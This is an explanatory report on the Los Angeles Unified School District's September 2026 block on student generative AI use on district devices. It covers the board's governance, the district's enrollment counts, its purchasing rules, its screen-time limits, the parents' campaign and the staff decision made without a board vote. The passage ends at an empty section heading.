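# Los Angeles Unified's September 2026 limits on student AI use and the district's record with education technology

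## What is Los Angeles Unified, and who runs it?

The Los Angeles Unified School District (LAUSD) runs the public schools of Los Angeles and a number of neighbouring cities. Only New York City's school system is larger. In September 2026 the district blocked its students from using generative AI (software that produces new text, images or other content in response to a user's instructions) on the laptops and tablets it lends them. The block covers the 2026-27 school year, while the district reviews its AI policies (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). Critics have compared it with the district's earlier spending on technology, especially a chatbot named Ed that lasted about three months and a plan to give every student an iPad. Much of that argument depends on who in the district can make which decisions, and whose money pays for them.

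### The board, the superintendent and the staff

Voters elect a seven-member Board of Education, with one member for each of seven areas of the city and its surroundings. Members serve four years, and three or four seats are up for election every even-numbered year, according to Ballotpedia's *Los Angeles Unified School District*. In 2026, incumbents won all three seats on the ballot in the June primary against few challengers, LAist's *LAUSD students head back to school* (2026) reported, so the board's membership did not change. LAUSD's *Fingertip Facts* (2016) describes the district, the country's second largest, as the largest with an elected board. New York's district is larger but has no elected board of this kind.

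The board appoints a superintendent to run the district. Andrés Chait has held the post since 24 June 2026, after the board chose him unanimously in closed session, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LAUSD names Andrés Chait as new superintendent after Carvalho's resignation* (2026). He had already been doing the job since February, when the board put his predecessor, Alberto Carvalho, on paid leave after the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, according to Dale's *Alberto Carvalho resigns as LAUSD superintendent after four months on leave* (2026). When Carvalho resigned in June, authorities had neither explained their investigation nor accused him of any crime, according to AP's *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search*. Chait has spent nearly three decades in the district. Carvalho came from Miami's schools, and his predecessor, Austin Beutner, had been an investment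 banker and publisher of the *Los Angeles Times*.

The board has the final say on money, but it doesn't vote on each purchase before staff make it. Section 17604 of California's Education Code lets a school board delegate its purchasing power, and the Los Angeles board did so on 8 May 2018. Staff sign contracts, and the board ratifies them afterwards in batches. LAUSD's *Approval of Procurement Actions* (2020) lists one such batch, which included professional service contracts of up to $250,000, purchase orders, room rentals, travel and books. The board could refuse to ratify, but in another report LAUSD staff warned it that refusal "would likely result in costly litigation" if the district stopped paying a vendor or tried to get money back. Ratification is therefore a fairly weak check, since the contract already exists when the board votes.

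Staff also run the district's computers and web filters, and they introduced the AI block. They explained it at the first meeting of the board's Generative AI Ad Hoc Committee, which is to recommend longer-term rules. Dale (2026) reported that the block surprised board members in the room.

The Los Angeles County Office of Education oversees the finances of local districts. It intervened in Los Angeles Unified in July 2026, after the board approved new contracts with the district's largest unions. The county appointed a fiscal adviser, who cannot overrule the board or the superintendent, according to LAist. The district plans to spend $2 billion more than it takes in during 2026-27 and to cover the difference from reserves built largely from federal pandemic relief. It expects to be $231 million short by November 2027. If the district asks the state for an emergency loan, the board would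 lose its decision-making power, probably for years.

### How many students it has

Reports put the district's enrolment anywhere from 378,000 to more than half a million. The figures differ mainly because they count different schools.

The lowest figure is the one that goes with the AI block. It is the district's projection for 2026-27, from transitional kindergarten (a school year for four-year-olds) through twelfth grade. It continues a series that stood at 409,108 in 2024-25 and 392,654 in 2025-26, according to LAist's *LA Unified Loses Students Across the District as Immigration Sweeps Intensify* (2025). The district takes this count on what it calls Norm Day, the fifth or sixth Friday of the school year, and then reassigns teachers to match. In 2025 Norm Day fell on 19 September, as Our Weekly's *ICE raids affecting student enrollment in LAUSD* (2025) noted. (The same article gives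 the figure on the district's website as 429,000, which is higher than either of those counts and presumably older.)

The California Department of Education's *Largest & Smallest Public School Districts* (2026) gives the state's count for the same school year as 497,105. The state counts on the first Wednesday in October, according to the department's *2025–26 Annual Enrollment* (2026), so the two counts are only twelve days apart, and enrollment growth can't explain the difference of 104,000 students.

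Charter schools, which are publicly funded but operate under their own charters, almost certainly account for the difference. Los Angeles has two kinds. Locally funded charters, also called affiliated charters, get their money through the district, which includes their students in its count. Directly funded charters, also called independent charters, get their money from the state and largely run themselves. Innovate Public Schools (2026), an advocacy group, used state files for 2024-25 and excluded directly funded charters. It counted 338,707 low-income students, 83% of the total, which implies about 408,000 students in all, close to the district's 409,108. LAUSD's *Fingertip Facts* (2015) listed 542,433 students in regular schools and affiliated charters, plus 101,060 in independent charters, a number about the size of today's gap.

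Enrollment totals above 500,000, such as the one AP used in June 2026, may come from an earlier year or include adult students. The 2015 fact sheet listed 89,340 adult students in addition to its K-12 total.

The right figure for the AI block is therefore 378,000, though it counts all enrolled students, including four-year-olds, not just those who had been using AI. The earlier rule allowed only students aged 13 and over to use AI tools, so the number who lost access must be much smaller.

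The district's own schools and affiliated charters have lost roughly 30% of their students since 2015-16. This affects the district's funding because California pays districts according to how many students attend each day.

### Generative AI and school devices

Student-facing AI is AI that students use themselves. For example, Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026) showed students at one school trying Google's Gemini app for the first time. If their teacher uses the same app to draft a quiz, that isn't student-facing AI. A district can therefore forbid student use and allow teacher use without changing what it buys.

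A good deal of generative AI doesn't come as a chatbot at all. Education Week (2026) listed several kinds of school software with AI built in:

- Canva and PowerPoint, where it helps students with the visuals and layout of a presentation
- translation tools for students who are learning English
- some programs that read text aloud
- Google Search, which now summarises its results with generative AI by default

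Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, rated Google's summaries and its separate "AI mode" as unacceptable for children. In November 2026, Google announced that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI. The district said it was reviewing the announcement (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*).

A web filter is software that blocks sites and apps a school doesn't allow students to open. Los Angeles Unified uses one called Lightspeed. On a district Chromebook (an inexpensive laptop built around Google's browser), sites that Lightspeed classes as AI tools won't load. Dale reported that the filter also works on a family computer while the student is signed in to their district account. Filtering by category works for chatbots that have their own site, but much less well for AI features built into other software. To remove the image generator from a design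 program with the filter alone, a school would have to block the whole program.

A one-to-one programme gives every student their own device for schoolwork. A seventh-grader, for example, carries the same Chromebook from maths to history. Under the older arrangement, classes took turns using a cart of laptops. The 2013 iPad plan was meant to be a one-to-one programme for the whole district.

### How the district buys technology

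Section 20111 of California's Public Contract Code requires a school district to invite bids when it wants to spend more than a set amount on equipment, supplies or most services. The district must give the contract to the lowest responsible bidder or reject every bid. The amount rises with inflation and is $119,100 for 2026, according to Enomoto (2026), in *Competitive Bid Limit Increase to $119,100*. Professional services, such as specialist advice, are exempt. Section 20118.2 lets districts consider factors besides price when they buy computers and software, on the reasoning that the cheapest option may not work.

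Los Angeles Unified adds its own steps to the state's purchasing rules. The table combines the 2026 state limit with the district's rules in LAUSD's *Procurement Manual* (2022) and *Procurement Policies and Federal Procurement Requirements for Goods and Services* (2025). In a "request for proposals," vendors describe what they would do and what they would charge, and staff then score the answers.

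| Value of purchase | Goods and general services | Professional services |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 | No competition required | No competition required |
| $25,000 to $119,100 | Three informal quotes | Informal request for proposals |
| $119,100 to $250,000 | Formal bidding | Informal request for proposals |
| Over $250,000 | Formal bidding, with senior staff approval | Formal request for proposals, with senior staff approval |

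The Information Technology Division must approve all technology systems, software and hardware, whatever the price. Staff can award professional services contracts of up to $250,000 without the board's approval. The board must approve larger contracts in advance, as well as any that would bring one contractor's work for a single division above $500,000 within twelve months. In both cases, the contractor may not start until the board has voted. The manual also prohibits kickbacks and splitting a purchase to stay under a limit.

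The district can legally buy without holding its own competition in several ways. Staff can make a "single-source" purchase if they can justify choosing a particular vendor. For goods and general services, they can "piggyback" on a contract that another public agency has already made. The district requires no competition for instructional materials at any price, unless it buys them with federal money. The lack of a separate bidding contest for a large technology contract therefore does not by itself show that anyone broke a rule.

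The district's money comes from two sources that it has to keep separate. The operating budget pays for salaries and the daily running of schools. Most of it comes from the state, according to LAist, with federal money for particular purposes such as supporting low-income students and those with disabilities. Bond money is borrowed with voters' approval, and property owners repay it through their taxes over decades. The district's 2016 fact sheet described its bond funds as "devoted only to school construction and modernization". It is debatable whether a tablet that lasts a few years counts as modernising a school, and the question became pressing when the district used bond money for iPads.

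### Superintendents and main events, 2013 to December 2026

- June 2013: The board approves the first large purchase of iPads under John Deasy, superintendent since 2011.
- August 2014: Deasy suspends the iPad contract with Apple.
- October 2014: Deasy resigns, and Ramon Cortines, a former superintendent, returns to replace him.
- December 2014: FBI agents collect district records about the iPad purchase.
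- January 2016: The board appoints Michelle King, a longtime district administrator.
- February 2017: Federal prosecutors end the iPad inquiry without bringing charges.
- September 2017: King goes on medical leave, and Vivian Ekchian takes over her duties.
- May 2018: Austin Beutner becomes superintendent.
- March 2020: Schools close because of the pandemic, and teaching moves online.
- July 2021: Megan Reilly becomes interim superintendent after Beutner leaves.
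- February 2022: Alberto Carvalho becomes superintendent.
- March 2024: The district launches Ed, a chatbot built by the startup AllHere.
- June 2024: The district shelves Ed as AllHere collapses.
- November 2024: Federal prosecutors charge AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with fraud.
- February 2026: The FBI searches Carvalho's home and office; the board puts him on leave, and Chait becomes acting superintendent.
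- June 2026: The board adopts limits on student screen time and creates the AI committee.
- 21 June 2026: Carvalho's resignation takes effect.
- 24 June 2026: The board appoints Chait superintendent.
- 2 September 2026: Staff announce the AI block at the committee's first meeting.
- November 2026: The district reviews Google's new condition for using its search engine in schools.
- 9 December 2026: Date set for the committee's next meeting, with three more to follow by April 2027.

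## What did Los Angeles Unified restrict in September 2026?

The Los Angeles block applies to students in every grade, on laptops and tablets that the district lends them. A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive, a news site for school administrators, that it covers the 2026-27 school year. But Blume reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (2026) that officials told board members on 2 September the tools would be unavailable until further notice. The AI committee is due to send its recommendations to the board by the end of the school year, but staff could presumably lift the block sooner or keep it in place longer.

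The block covers all grades but mainly affects teenagers, from about eighth grade up. It changed little for younger children, because the board's new screen-time policy keeps students off school screens until second grade and the district had barred under-13s from AI tools since 2023. The block presumably doesn't apply to independent charter schools, which don't seem to be part of the district's count of 378,000 students.

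### Which tools the block covers

In the news reports, officials described the block by category and didn't list products. The category Dale reported, "AI tool," plainly includes standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

It should also include Google's Gemini, though this is harder to determine because Gemini also appears inside other Google products. In August 2026, Google opened a Gemini tab to students of all ages in Google Classroom, which many schools use to hand out and collect work. Students can use the tab to make flashcards and practice quizzes, get help with maths and writing, and generate images. Jiang reported in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (2026) that the tab appears only in districts that had already given students access to Gemini.

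The district's description, "all generative AI tools", would also cover the Gemini features in Google Docs, Sheets and Slides, which can draft text or make pictures. The web filter can't remove these features without blocking Docs itself, which students need for schoolwork. The practical method is to turn them off in the district's Google settings. Google told schools that administrators can do this at any time.

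Google's search engine, with its AI-written summaries, is the largest exception. As of July 2026, a school could not turn off the AI without turning off Search, according to *Google's AI Search Is a Minefield for Schools* (2026). Klein reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) that the district kept Search and told students not to interact with the summaries. This instruction is odd because the summary appears at the top of the page without the student asking for it. It makes more sense for Google's "AI mode", where the student has to choose to start a conversation. Google's new condition for schools, which the district was reviewing in November, may force a clearer decision.

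Teachers can still use AI on district devices. Blume reported that the district had not barred them, although Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) described a moratorium on "AI use on school devices", which would also cover staff.

The block also doesn't cover what students do on their own phones and computers when they aren't using their district accounts. Pia Sadaqatmal, the district's chief academic officer, told the committee that the district didn't yet have a policy on devices it doesn't own.

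### How the district enforces it

The Lightspeed filter does most of the blocking on Chromebooks. David Cooper, a senior director of information technology, said the district has a comparable tool for tablets.

Reports of the committee meeting differ on what happens when a student signs in to a district account on a personal computer. Blume reported that Douglas Le, the interim chief information officer, said the district can track AI use there. Dale reported that the software still blocks AI tools. Both can be true, because a filter that checks each page a student requests can block the page and record the attempt. Dale's account is more specific, so the district probably does both.

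Whether the filter applies probably also depends on how the student signs in. Dale wrote of a student signing in to a district "profile". In Google's Chrome browser, a profile is a set of bookmarks, settings and add-ons tied to an account, and a school can make its filter load with every profile it manages. The filter would then run whenever a student opened Chrome under the district profile. It might not run if the student logged in to the same account through a different browser, though the district could still keep Gemini switched off for that account and see some of what the student did in the district's Google services. The published accounts don't go into this much detail.

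The block also works away from school and off the school's wifi. It applies to district laptops at home, and it can apply on a computer the district doesn't manage when a student signs in to their school account.

The district also backs up the filter with written rules. LAUSD's *Responsible Use Policy (RUP) for District Computer and Network Systems* (2023) requires schools to hand out and collect a form each year, which students and parents sign. The policy covers district devices everywhere and personal devices on the district's network. Students promise not to get around the filter, whether with proxy servers (relays that disguise which site a person is visiting) or by other means. At school, they also may not connect a district laptop to the internet through a phone. They accept that the district can monitor what they do online and copy or delete their files. A student who breaks these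 rules can lose access or face discipline, up to suspension or expulsion in serious cases.

The district enforces its AI block more strictly than its screen-time limits. Chatbots won't open on a district laptop, but students can keep working after they reach the daily screen-time limit because the tracking software doesn't shut the device off, according to Michigan Public's *The school year begins in LA with one big change* (2026). The software collects data for the district to study at the end of the year. Le said Lightspeed can record the use of each app "to the second", and that families, teachers and the board will eventually be able to see the figures.

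### A tenth-grader with an essay to write

Suppose a fifteen-year-old in tenth grade has an essay due on *Macbeth* and wants a chatbot to help with the outline.

The chatbot's site doesn't load on a district laptop at school. It might have loaded in the previous school year if the district had approved the chatbot, the teacher had told the class to use it and the student had taken the required lesson on behaving responsibly online.

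The student takes the same laptop home and tries again on the family's wifi. The site still doesn't load, because the laptop belongs to the district and the filter is still running. Trying to get around the filter with a proxy server breaks the policy the student signed, even at home in the evening.

On a personal laptop, the filter still blocks the chatbot if the student is signed in to the district profile, and staff may be able to see the attempt. If the student signs out and switches to a personal account, the chatbot opens. Dale reported that the district has no technical means or policy to stop students from using AI on personal devices for schoolwork.

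Reaching a chatbot is easier still on a phone at home, where a student with a personal account and a mobile connection uses nothing the district runs. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Jiang noted that it works through personal accounts, not district ones. (Claude should be off limits anyway, because Anthropic doesn't allow minors to use it.) The district has banned phone use during school hours since 2025, according to Creative Collaboration's *The AI policies at the nation's largest school districts* (2026), and its Responsible Use Policy also forbids students to go online at school through a personal data plan.

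The student must still follow the same policy's honesty rules, which have students promise to cite AI when they use it and not to present someone else's work as their own. A teacher may well have stricter rules for the essay. But the district's software has no record of what happened on the phone, so a teacher would have to notice the problem by reading the essay.

In this example, the block ends the only use of AI that a teacher would have supervised. The district has never controlled the student's phone at home.

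### The rules it replaced

*America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the district previously banned ChatGPT in December 2022, soon after the chatbot's release and shortly before New York City did the same. The 2026 block applies to a whole category of software, while the earlier ban covered only ChatGPT, the product most schools were worried about at the time.

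The first ban didn't last. By August 2023, Alberto Carvalho, then superintendent, was saying that the district was looking into a more permissive policy. On 9 October 2023, its technology office added AI to the Responsible Use Policy, replacing a version that was two weeks old. The new version barred students under 13 from using AI or social media. It didn't explicitly permit older students to use AI, but it implied that they could by having them promise to keep personal information out of their prompts and to cite AI as a source.

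A second bulletin followed in April 2024, a month after the district launched Ed, its own chatbot. Creative Collaboration reported that the bulletin limited everyone to district-approved tools and required teachers to get parents' consent before using certain apps with students. Users had to check AI's answers for errors and bias, and could not upload copyrighted or confidential material.

By the summer of 2026, the rule for students had several conditions, and no single report lists all of them. The spokesperson told K-12 Dive that students could use approved tools only if they were at least 13, had completed lessons in digital citizenship (safe and responsible behaviour online) and had reviewed the Responsible Use Policy. Dale, in *How will LAUSD students use AI?*, added that they could do so only at a teacher's direction. Creative Collaboration also mentioned approval by administrators.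 The reports don't establish how closely schools followed these conditions.

Dale's 1 September article described this as the district's current policy, as did the committee's chair, Kelly Gonez. She said on 2 September that she had expected last year's rules to still be in force. Staff had changed them without a board vote.

### What remains unclear

The district doesn't appear to have published a bulletin setting out the block. Its known terms come from what officials told the committee and reporters, and from the spokesperson's email. The district also posted the meeting's agenda, presentations and video on its *Generative AI Ad Hoc Committee* (2026) page. Nick Melvoin, a board member on the committee, didn't object to the block, but he told staff at the time that if it was the policy, the district should publicise it.

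Without a written rule, teachers have little guidance for the many borderline cases. Victor Lee, a Stanford professor who studies AI in education, told Klein that districts announcing bans probably mean to turn off chatbots and tools that write an essay or solve a maths problem for a student. He expected "weird, unexpected edge cases" in which a teacher or parent can't tell whether a program with some generative AI is allowed.

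Assistive technology is probably the most serious of these cases. A student with dyslexia or poor eyesight may depend on a read-aloud tool that uses generative AI. The student's individualized education program, the legal document that sets out the support a school must give a student with a disability, may even include that tool. The public accounts of the block don't mention an exemption. The district probably didn't mean to take these tools away, and it may well be handling them case by case, but parents have no published rule to cite.

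Translation apps raise the same problem. A student who is still learning English might use one to follow a science worksheet. If the app uses generative AI, it fits the district's definition because it produces new text in response to what the student types. But it doesn't do the assignment for the student the way an essay-writing chatbot would.

Reading and maths programs are harder to sort because their makers can add AI to a product that a school already uses. Suppose a maths program starts to offer hints that a language model writes for each student. If the filter still classes the program as educational software, it will probably load with the hints included. If the filter reclassifies it as AI, the class may lose the entire program. Much therefore depends on how Lightspeed sorts a site and whether district staff correct it. The screen-time policy's exemption for virtual textbooks covers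 only hours of use, not whether an AI tutor inside the textbook is acceptable.

Even ordinary typing can raise the question. Lee pointed out that predictive text in emails and messages used to rely on an older kind of AI, and that some versions now use generative AI. Nobody seems to want to ban students from accepting a suggested word, but suggestions can extend to a sentence or a paragraph, and the district hasn't published a rule for when help with typing counts as the AI it has blocked.

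It is also unclear whether a teacher can put a chatbot on the classroom screen and ask it questions from the class. Teachers may use chatbots and students may not, but here the students would, in a sense, be using AI without touching a device.

The district appears to have left the block unchanged through early December 2026. On 9 October, LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) reported that education experts and students had mixed reactions to the restrictions. The committee was scheduled to meet on 21 October.

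## Who decided on the block, and what led to it?

Senior staff decided on the Los Angeles block, and the elected board found out afterwards. The board had already spent the spring of 2026 cutting back screens in classrooms under pressure from an organised group of parents. The same parents had been asking for a halt to student AI use since at least June.

### The screen-time resolution

Nick Melvoin, whose board district includes West Hollywood and some of the beach cities, wrote the resolution that started the process. He gave notice of it on 10 March 2026, with two other members and the board's student member as co-sponsors, according to the video index for LAUSD's *Apr 21, 2026 Board of Education Meeting* (2026). Kelly Gonez and Rocío Rivas, the board's vice president, had joined them by the time the board passed it on 21 April, as LAUSD's *L.A. Unified Board Approves Board Member Nick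 Melvoin’s Resolution* records. Five of the seven elected members were then sponsors.

The resolution required staff to write a policy for 2026-27 with a maximum screen time for each grade, but it did not specify the number of minutes. The policy also had to bar student devices through first grade and prohibit "student-led" use of YouTube or other streaming sites, though a teacher could presumably still show a video to the class. Yu (2026) reported that the resolution also called for schools to encourage work with pen and paper.

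A separate clause required staff to review all the district's classroom technology contracts and report on them in public. The teachers' union values the contracts at $1.6 billion, according to Spotlight PA (2026), and the review should show whether that figure is right. The Educator's Room reported that parts of the audience cheered when board members spoke of reviewing i-Ready, a program of reading and maths lessons and tests. The review may matter more than the minutes, because staff sign most contracts before the board ratifies them in batches, so members seldom have reason to look at all of them together.

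Melvoin argued mainly that the district had sent every child home with a device in 2020 and never reconsidered once the children came back. He also cited studies linking heavy screen use to anxiety, depression, vision problems, addictive behaviour and poor results at school, according to the San Fernando Valley Sun (2026). Langreo and Prothero (2026) noted in *Nation’s 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use* that research on screen time in classrooms is more limited, so schools have to extrapolate from broader findings.

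The April vote was 6-0 with one recusal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits*, though most reports called it unanimous. The recused member was almost certainly Scott Schmerelson, the board president, since the district's announcement quotes the other six in favour. He also sat out the June vote because he owns stock in Google.

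### The limits for each grade

Staff showed the board a draft on 19 May, and the board approved the final policy on 23 June. Dale and Yu (2026) reported that the district heard from nearly 19,000 people between those dates. Respondents most often raised students' focus and attention, followed by mental health, online safety and privacy.

The table compares the May draft, as EdCal (the newspaper of California's school administrators) described it, with the limits that Dale and Yu reported after the June vote.

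| Grades | Draft, May 2026 | Adopted, June 2026 | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preschool to 1st | None | None | August 2026 |
| 2nd and 3rd | Up to 20 minutes a day | 20 minutes a day or 100 a week | November 2026 |
| 4th and 5th | Up to 30 minutes a day | 30 minutes a day or 150 a week | November 2026 |
| 6th to 8th | 60 to 120 minutes a day, as a recommendation | 60 minutes a week for each subject, 360 in total | January 2027 |
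| 9th to 12th | 90 to 180 minutes a day, as a recommendation | 90 minutes a week for each subject, 600 in total | January 2027 |

Homework counts towards the limit, including in high school according to PBS.

K-12 Dive reported looser limits of 60 minutes a day for second to fifth grade and 120 minutes a day for middle and high school, which are probably the limits staff brought to the June meeting. Melvoin then won an amendment that lowered the limits for several grades. It also divided them by subject from sixth grade up, on the grounds that five or six teachers who share a student can't easily coordinate a daily total. Good Morning America reported the same lower figures as Dale and Yu for elementary and middle school.

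With six subjects, a middle schooler's weekly total is exactly 360 minutes and a high schooler's is 540. The 600-minute cap therefore affects only high schoolers who take seven or more subjects.

The policy exempts district and state tests, students with disabilities who need a device, and subjects that depend on computers, such as computer science, graphic design and yearbook. It blocks streaming services and gaming platforms that the district hasn't approved. The LA Local told parents in August that the block on YouTube, social media and streaming applied "without teacher approval", so a teacher can still unlock YouTube. Elementary and middle school students can't use devices at lunch or recess, except for approved schoolwork.

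Staff phased in the limits partly because they had no way to measure compliance. Frances Baez, then the chief academic officer, told the board in May that the district first wanted to develop a way to monitor how much technology students were using, the Miami Herald reported. The tracking and blocking software costs about $1 million a year. Laptop carts, which let elementary classes share devices, could cost another $4.25 million if every class opts in.

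The district's own analysts had mixed feelings about the plan and warned that it could set back efforts to get technology to the students who need it most. Mireya Garcia, a mother and grandmother whose family shares one computer, told the board she didn't want the children to lose tools that help them read and learn. Board staff replied that students of any age could still borrow a device to use at home. But the analysts also noted that access to a device doesn't improve results by itself, and that families differ a good deal in how much supervision they can provide.

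Rivas voted for the policy despite doubts about counting minutes. She worried that teachers would stop assigning multimedia projects and that schools would audit classrooms "instead of evaluating learning outcomes". Richard Culatta, who heads ISTE+ASCD, an education association that promotes technology in schools, had made much the same objection in April. He told Langreo and Prothero that the district was regulating the quantity of technology when it should have regulated the quality.

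### What teachers said about the rollout

The first phase began when school opened in August. Armaghan Khan, who teaches science at Johnnie L. Cochran Middle School, told NPR that his class did about three quarters of its work on screens, as Michigan Public reported. His students simulate car crashes on their laptops to study Newton's laws, partly because the school has a lab but no budget for it. If his class meets for 50 minutes a day, three quarters of that time is nearly 190 minutes a week. From January, the limit for his subject will be 60 minutes a week, including homework. Khan said the policy and the lack of guidance that followed had surprised him: "I don't feel like I'm being set up for success."

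Kirti Baranwal, a teacher librarian in her 28th year with the district, thought limits were generally good but worried that taking screens away doesn't by itself give children anything else to do. After the district banned phones, she asked students how much time they spent on screens, and many said eight or ten hours a day.

Other teachers were more clearly for or against. A teacher named Soffer told Spotlight PA that she competed with the game Minecraft every day for her students' attention. But Dylan Elliot, who teaches fourth grade, argued in ABC7's *Will AI be banned in LAUSD classrooms?* (2026) that students should learn to use devices responsibly now because they will have to as adults.

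These are four people, chosen by reporters, in a district with thousands of teachers. The EdWeek Research Center found similarly mixed views when it surveyed 596 teachers, principals and district leaders across the country in February and March 2026. Majorities thought education technology harmed students' wellbeing, social development and behaviour in class, but a majority also thought it helped students engage with lessons and master the content, according to Langreo and Prothero's summary of the results.

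Pia Sadaqatmal, who succeeded Baez as chief academic officer, asked teachers to treat 2026-27 as a transition year. She told NPR there was no perfect way to introduce such a policy in a district of this size. Board member Sherlett Hendy Newbill had questioned the timeline in April, though she supported the resolution.

### The parents' campaign

The group Schools Beyond Screens pushed hardest for the limits. Lila Byock, a Los Angeles parent, founded it after talking to other parents about the devices their children had been using since the pandemic. It now has thousands of members and has spread to other parts of the country, according to OPB's *Several states — and the LA public schools — are setting limits* (2026). Anya Meksin, whose child attends a district elementary school, is its deputy director, and Bridie Lee helps lead its Los Angeles branch. Teachers also help run the group.

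The group says it doesn't oppose technology itself. EdCal quotes the group's website as supporting technology that is "intentional, limited, transparent, and genuinely useful". The group wants districts to block distractions on school devices, hold products to independent standards of effectiveness, and involve parents, teachers and students in writing the rules.

A coalition of parents, teachers and students pressed the district for more than a year before the April vote, and OPB described months of petitions and demonstrations. It is hard to tell how many board members the campaign persuaded. Three elected members were already sponsoring the resolution in March, before the public debate, and the board had banned phones before that. Still, two more members signed on within six weeks, and several members, including Gonez, who talked of "protecting their childhoods", used language close to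 the campaign's.

AI was part of the campaign from early on. Sandra Martinez Roe, a member with a fourth grader, told Langreo and Prothero in April that the growth of generative AI in schools was among her biggest concerns. She thought it was poorly vetted and a bad use of money that could pay for nurses, therapists and teaching assistants.

At the June meeting, Byock and other parents asked for lower limits on minutes and a moratorium on AI until the new committee had given more guidance. Melvoin's amendment at least partly met the first request, but the board didn't agree to the moratorium.

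By 1 September the group was going further, asking the district to block all student AI use until there was more research. That could take years, whereas the committee was due to report within the school year. Meksin told Dale (2026) that the district should throw out its AI policy and start with a basic question: "what is the benefit of these tools in education?"

### The meeting of 2 September

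The board created the Generative AI Ad Hoc Committee in June, when it also set the screen-time limits. The committee first met on the morning of 2 September. ABC7 was still reporting the old rule for students aged 13 and over that morning, and everyone outside the administration seems to have thought it was in force.

ABC7 also reported that the staff presentation listed several questions the district still had to resolve, including the age or grade at which schools should introduce AI and how to tell whether AI was improving teaching. It emerged in the meeting that staff had already settled the first question for the time being by barring students of all ages from using generative AI on district devices.

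Sadaqatmal and Douglas Le, the interim chief information officer, explained the block. Gonez, who chairs the committee, said that even as a board member she had assumed last year's policy still applied. She later said, smiling, "Breaking news here in the committee," according to Blume. She told the meeting that the change was important. Dale (2026) reported that she substantially agreed with it and thought it would give the committee time to think, but didn't expect the pause to be permanent.

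Melvoin didn't oppose the block either, but he was less comfortable with it. He said it "didn't really come from the board" and that he was of two minds about that. He also complained that, judging by the faces in the room, hardly anyone had heard of it.

The parents had come to demand a moratorium and had to change their speeches at the podium. Martinez Roe started to say that she was asking the district to act, then corrected herself to say that she was thanking it. Lee put aside her prepared statement and said that the district had "made history again" and that perhaps the group's work was done.

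Nobody seems to have established when the block began. Gonez said the policy was different "this school year", which suggests that the block started with classes in mid-August. If so, it had been in place for about three weeks before the board heard of it. Blume attributed the decision to senior administrators but did not name them.

Leadership turnover may help explain why the news was communicated so poorly. Alberto Carvalho had resigned, and Andrés Chait had become permanent superintendent only the day after the screen-time vote. Sadaqatmal was new to her job, and Le was an interim appointee.

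### The reasons officials gave, and the ones others supplied

A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would stay in place while the district reviewed how schools use AI for teaching and what safeguards students need. Sadaqatmal told Dale that AI is an emerging technology, that the district would adapt as necessary, and that it wanted to keep teaching and learning at the centre of its decision. Both statements describe a precaution, and neither official cited a particular harm, an incident in a school or a study.

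Blume also reports that administrators acted "in the spirit of complying with" the June vote on screen time. The phrase is Blume's, so it isn't clear how closely it follows what an official told the meeting. The vote only partly justifies the block. The screen-time policy limits minutes and allows more of them as students get older. An eleventh-grader may spend ten hours a week on a school laptop, but under the AI block none of that time can go to a chatbot. The block also does little to reduce screen time, since a student who can't open a chatbot will mostly use the same minutes for something else on the laptop. Both measures reflect a general wariness of technology in class, which is probably what Blume meant by the spirit of the vote.

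Klein wrote that the policies in both Los Angeles and New York grew out of parents' concern about education technology. States Newsroom's *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (2026) linked them to growing anxiety about what AI does to learning. Both explanations are plausible. Parents had lobbied this board in person for months, and the staff who imposed the block knew it. In the EdWeek survey, 61% of educators said most parents think schools have too much technology, though the sample was national and the question measured educators' beliefs about parents. But no official in these accounts said that the parents' campaign prompted the block.

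Two of the campaigners, Lee and Byock, welcomed the decision. Lee thanked staff for listening to the evidence. Byock told K-12 Dive that the restrictions in the two cities proved people could "reclaim US public schools from corporate influence." The district hadn't mentioned corporate influence. It said the block was a pause for review, which could end with AI companies' products back in every high school.

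Google opened Gemini to all ages in August, which may have affected the timing of the block. Any district that had switched Gemini on faced a new decision just as school began, and that would have given the technology staff a practical reason to act before the committee met. This is a guess, and officials didn't give this reason in Blume's, Dale's or K-12 Dive's reports. New York's announcement is a less likely cause, since the Los Angeles block was already in place by then.

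### Whether staff should have acted without a vote

Staff probably had the power to impose the block themselves. They run the district's web filter and decide every day which sites students can open. They had also written the 2023 rule that, by implication, let older students use AI. If that rule didn't need a board vote, the block probably didn't either.

The phone ban is also a precedent. The board voted for it in 2024, and staff then wrote the detailed rules. Officials presented those rules as final, and the board didn't need to vote on them, LAist reported.

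The federal government has left such choices to districts too. In August 2026 the US Department of Education warned schools in a letter not to confuse education technology with consumer technology, but it accepted that limits on school devices are a local decision, K-12 Dive reported. That leaves open who within a district should decide.

The phone precedent is weaker than it looks, because the board had already decided to ban phones and staff only worked out how. On AI, staff did something close to the opposite of what the board had decided. The board's June policy put no specific limits on student AI use and set up a committee to study the matter and bring recommendations back for a vote. Parents at that meeting were asking for an immediate moratorium. Staff imposed one about ten weeks later at most, before the committee had met.

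For the screen-time policy, Melvoin gave six weeks' notice of his resolution, staff published a draft, thousands of people responded, and the board amended the limits in open session. That process gave families like Garcia's a chance to object. Parents who relied on the old rule and teachers who had planned lessons around it lost that chance when the district took a shortcut to impose the AI block.

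The need to act quickly can sometimes excuse this, as it did in 2022, when the district banned ChatGPT and hardly any school had a policy on chatbots. But by the summer of 2026 the district had had an AI policy for almost three years, and no official described an emergency.

The best defence of the staff is that the block is a filter setting, so the district can quickly restore access if the committee recommends it for older students, whereas it couldn't undo any harm done while students waited for a policy. But the temporary block also shifts the burden of making the case from committee members who want a ban to those who want access, and if the committee can't agree, the block presumably stays.

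On balance, blocking the tools was defensible, but staff should have told the board. They could have switched off the tools in August, told all seven members the same day and asked for a vote at the next regular meeting. Staff would probably have won that vote, given how Gonez and Melvoin reacted.

### The committee and its work since September

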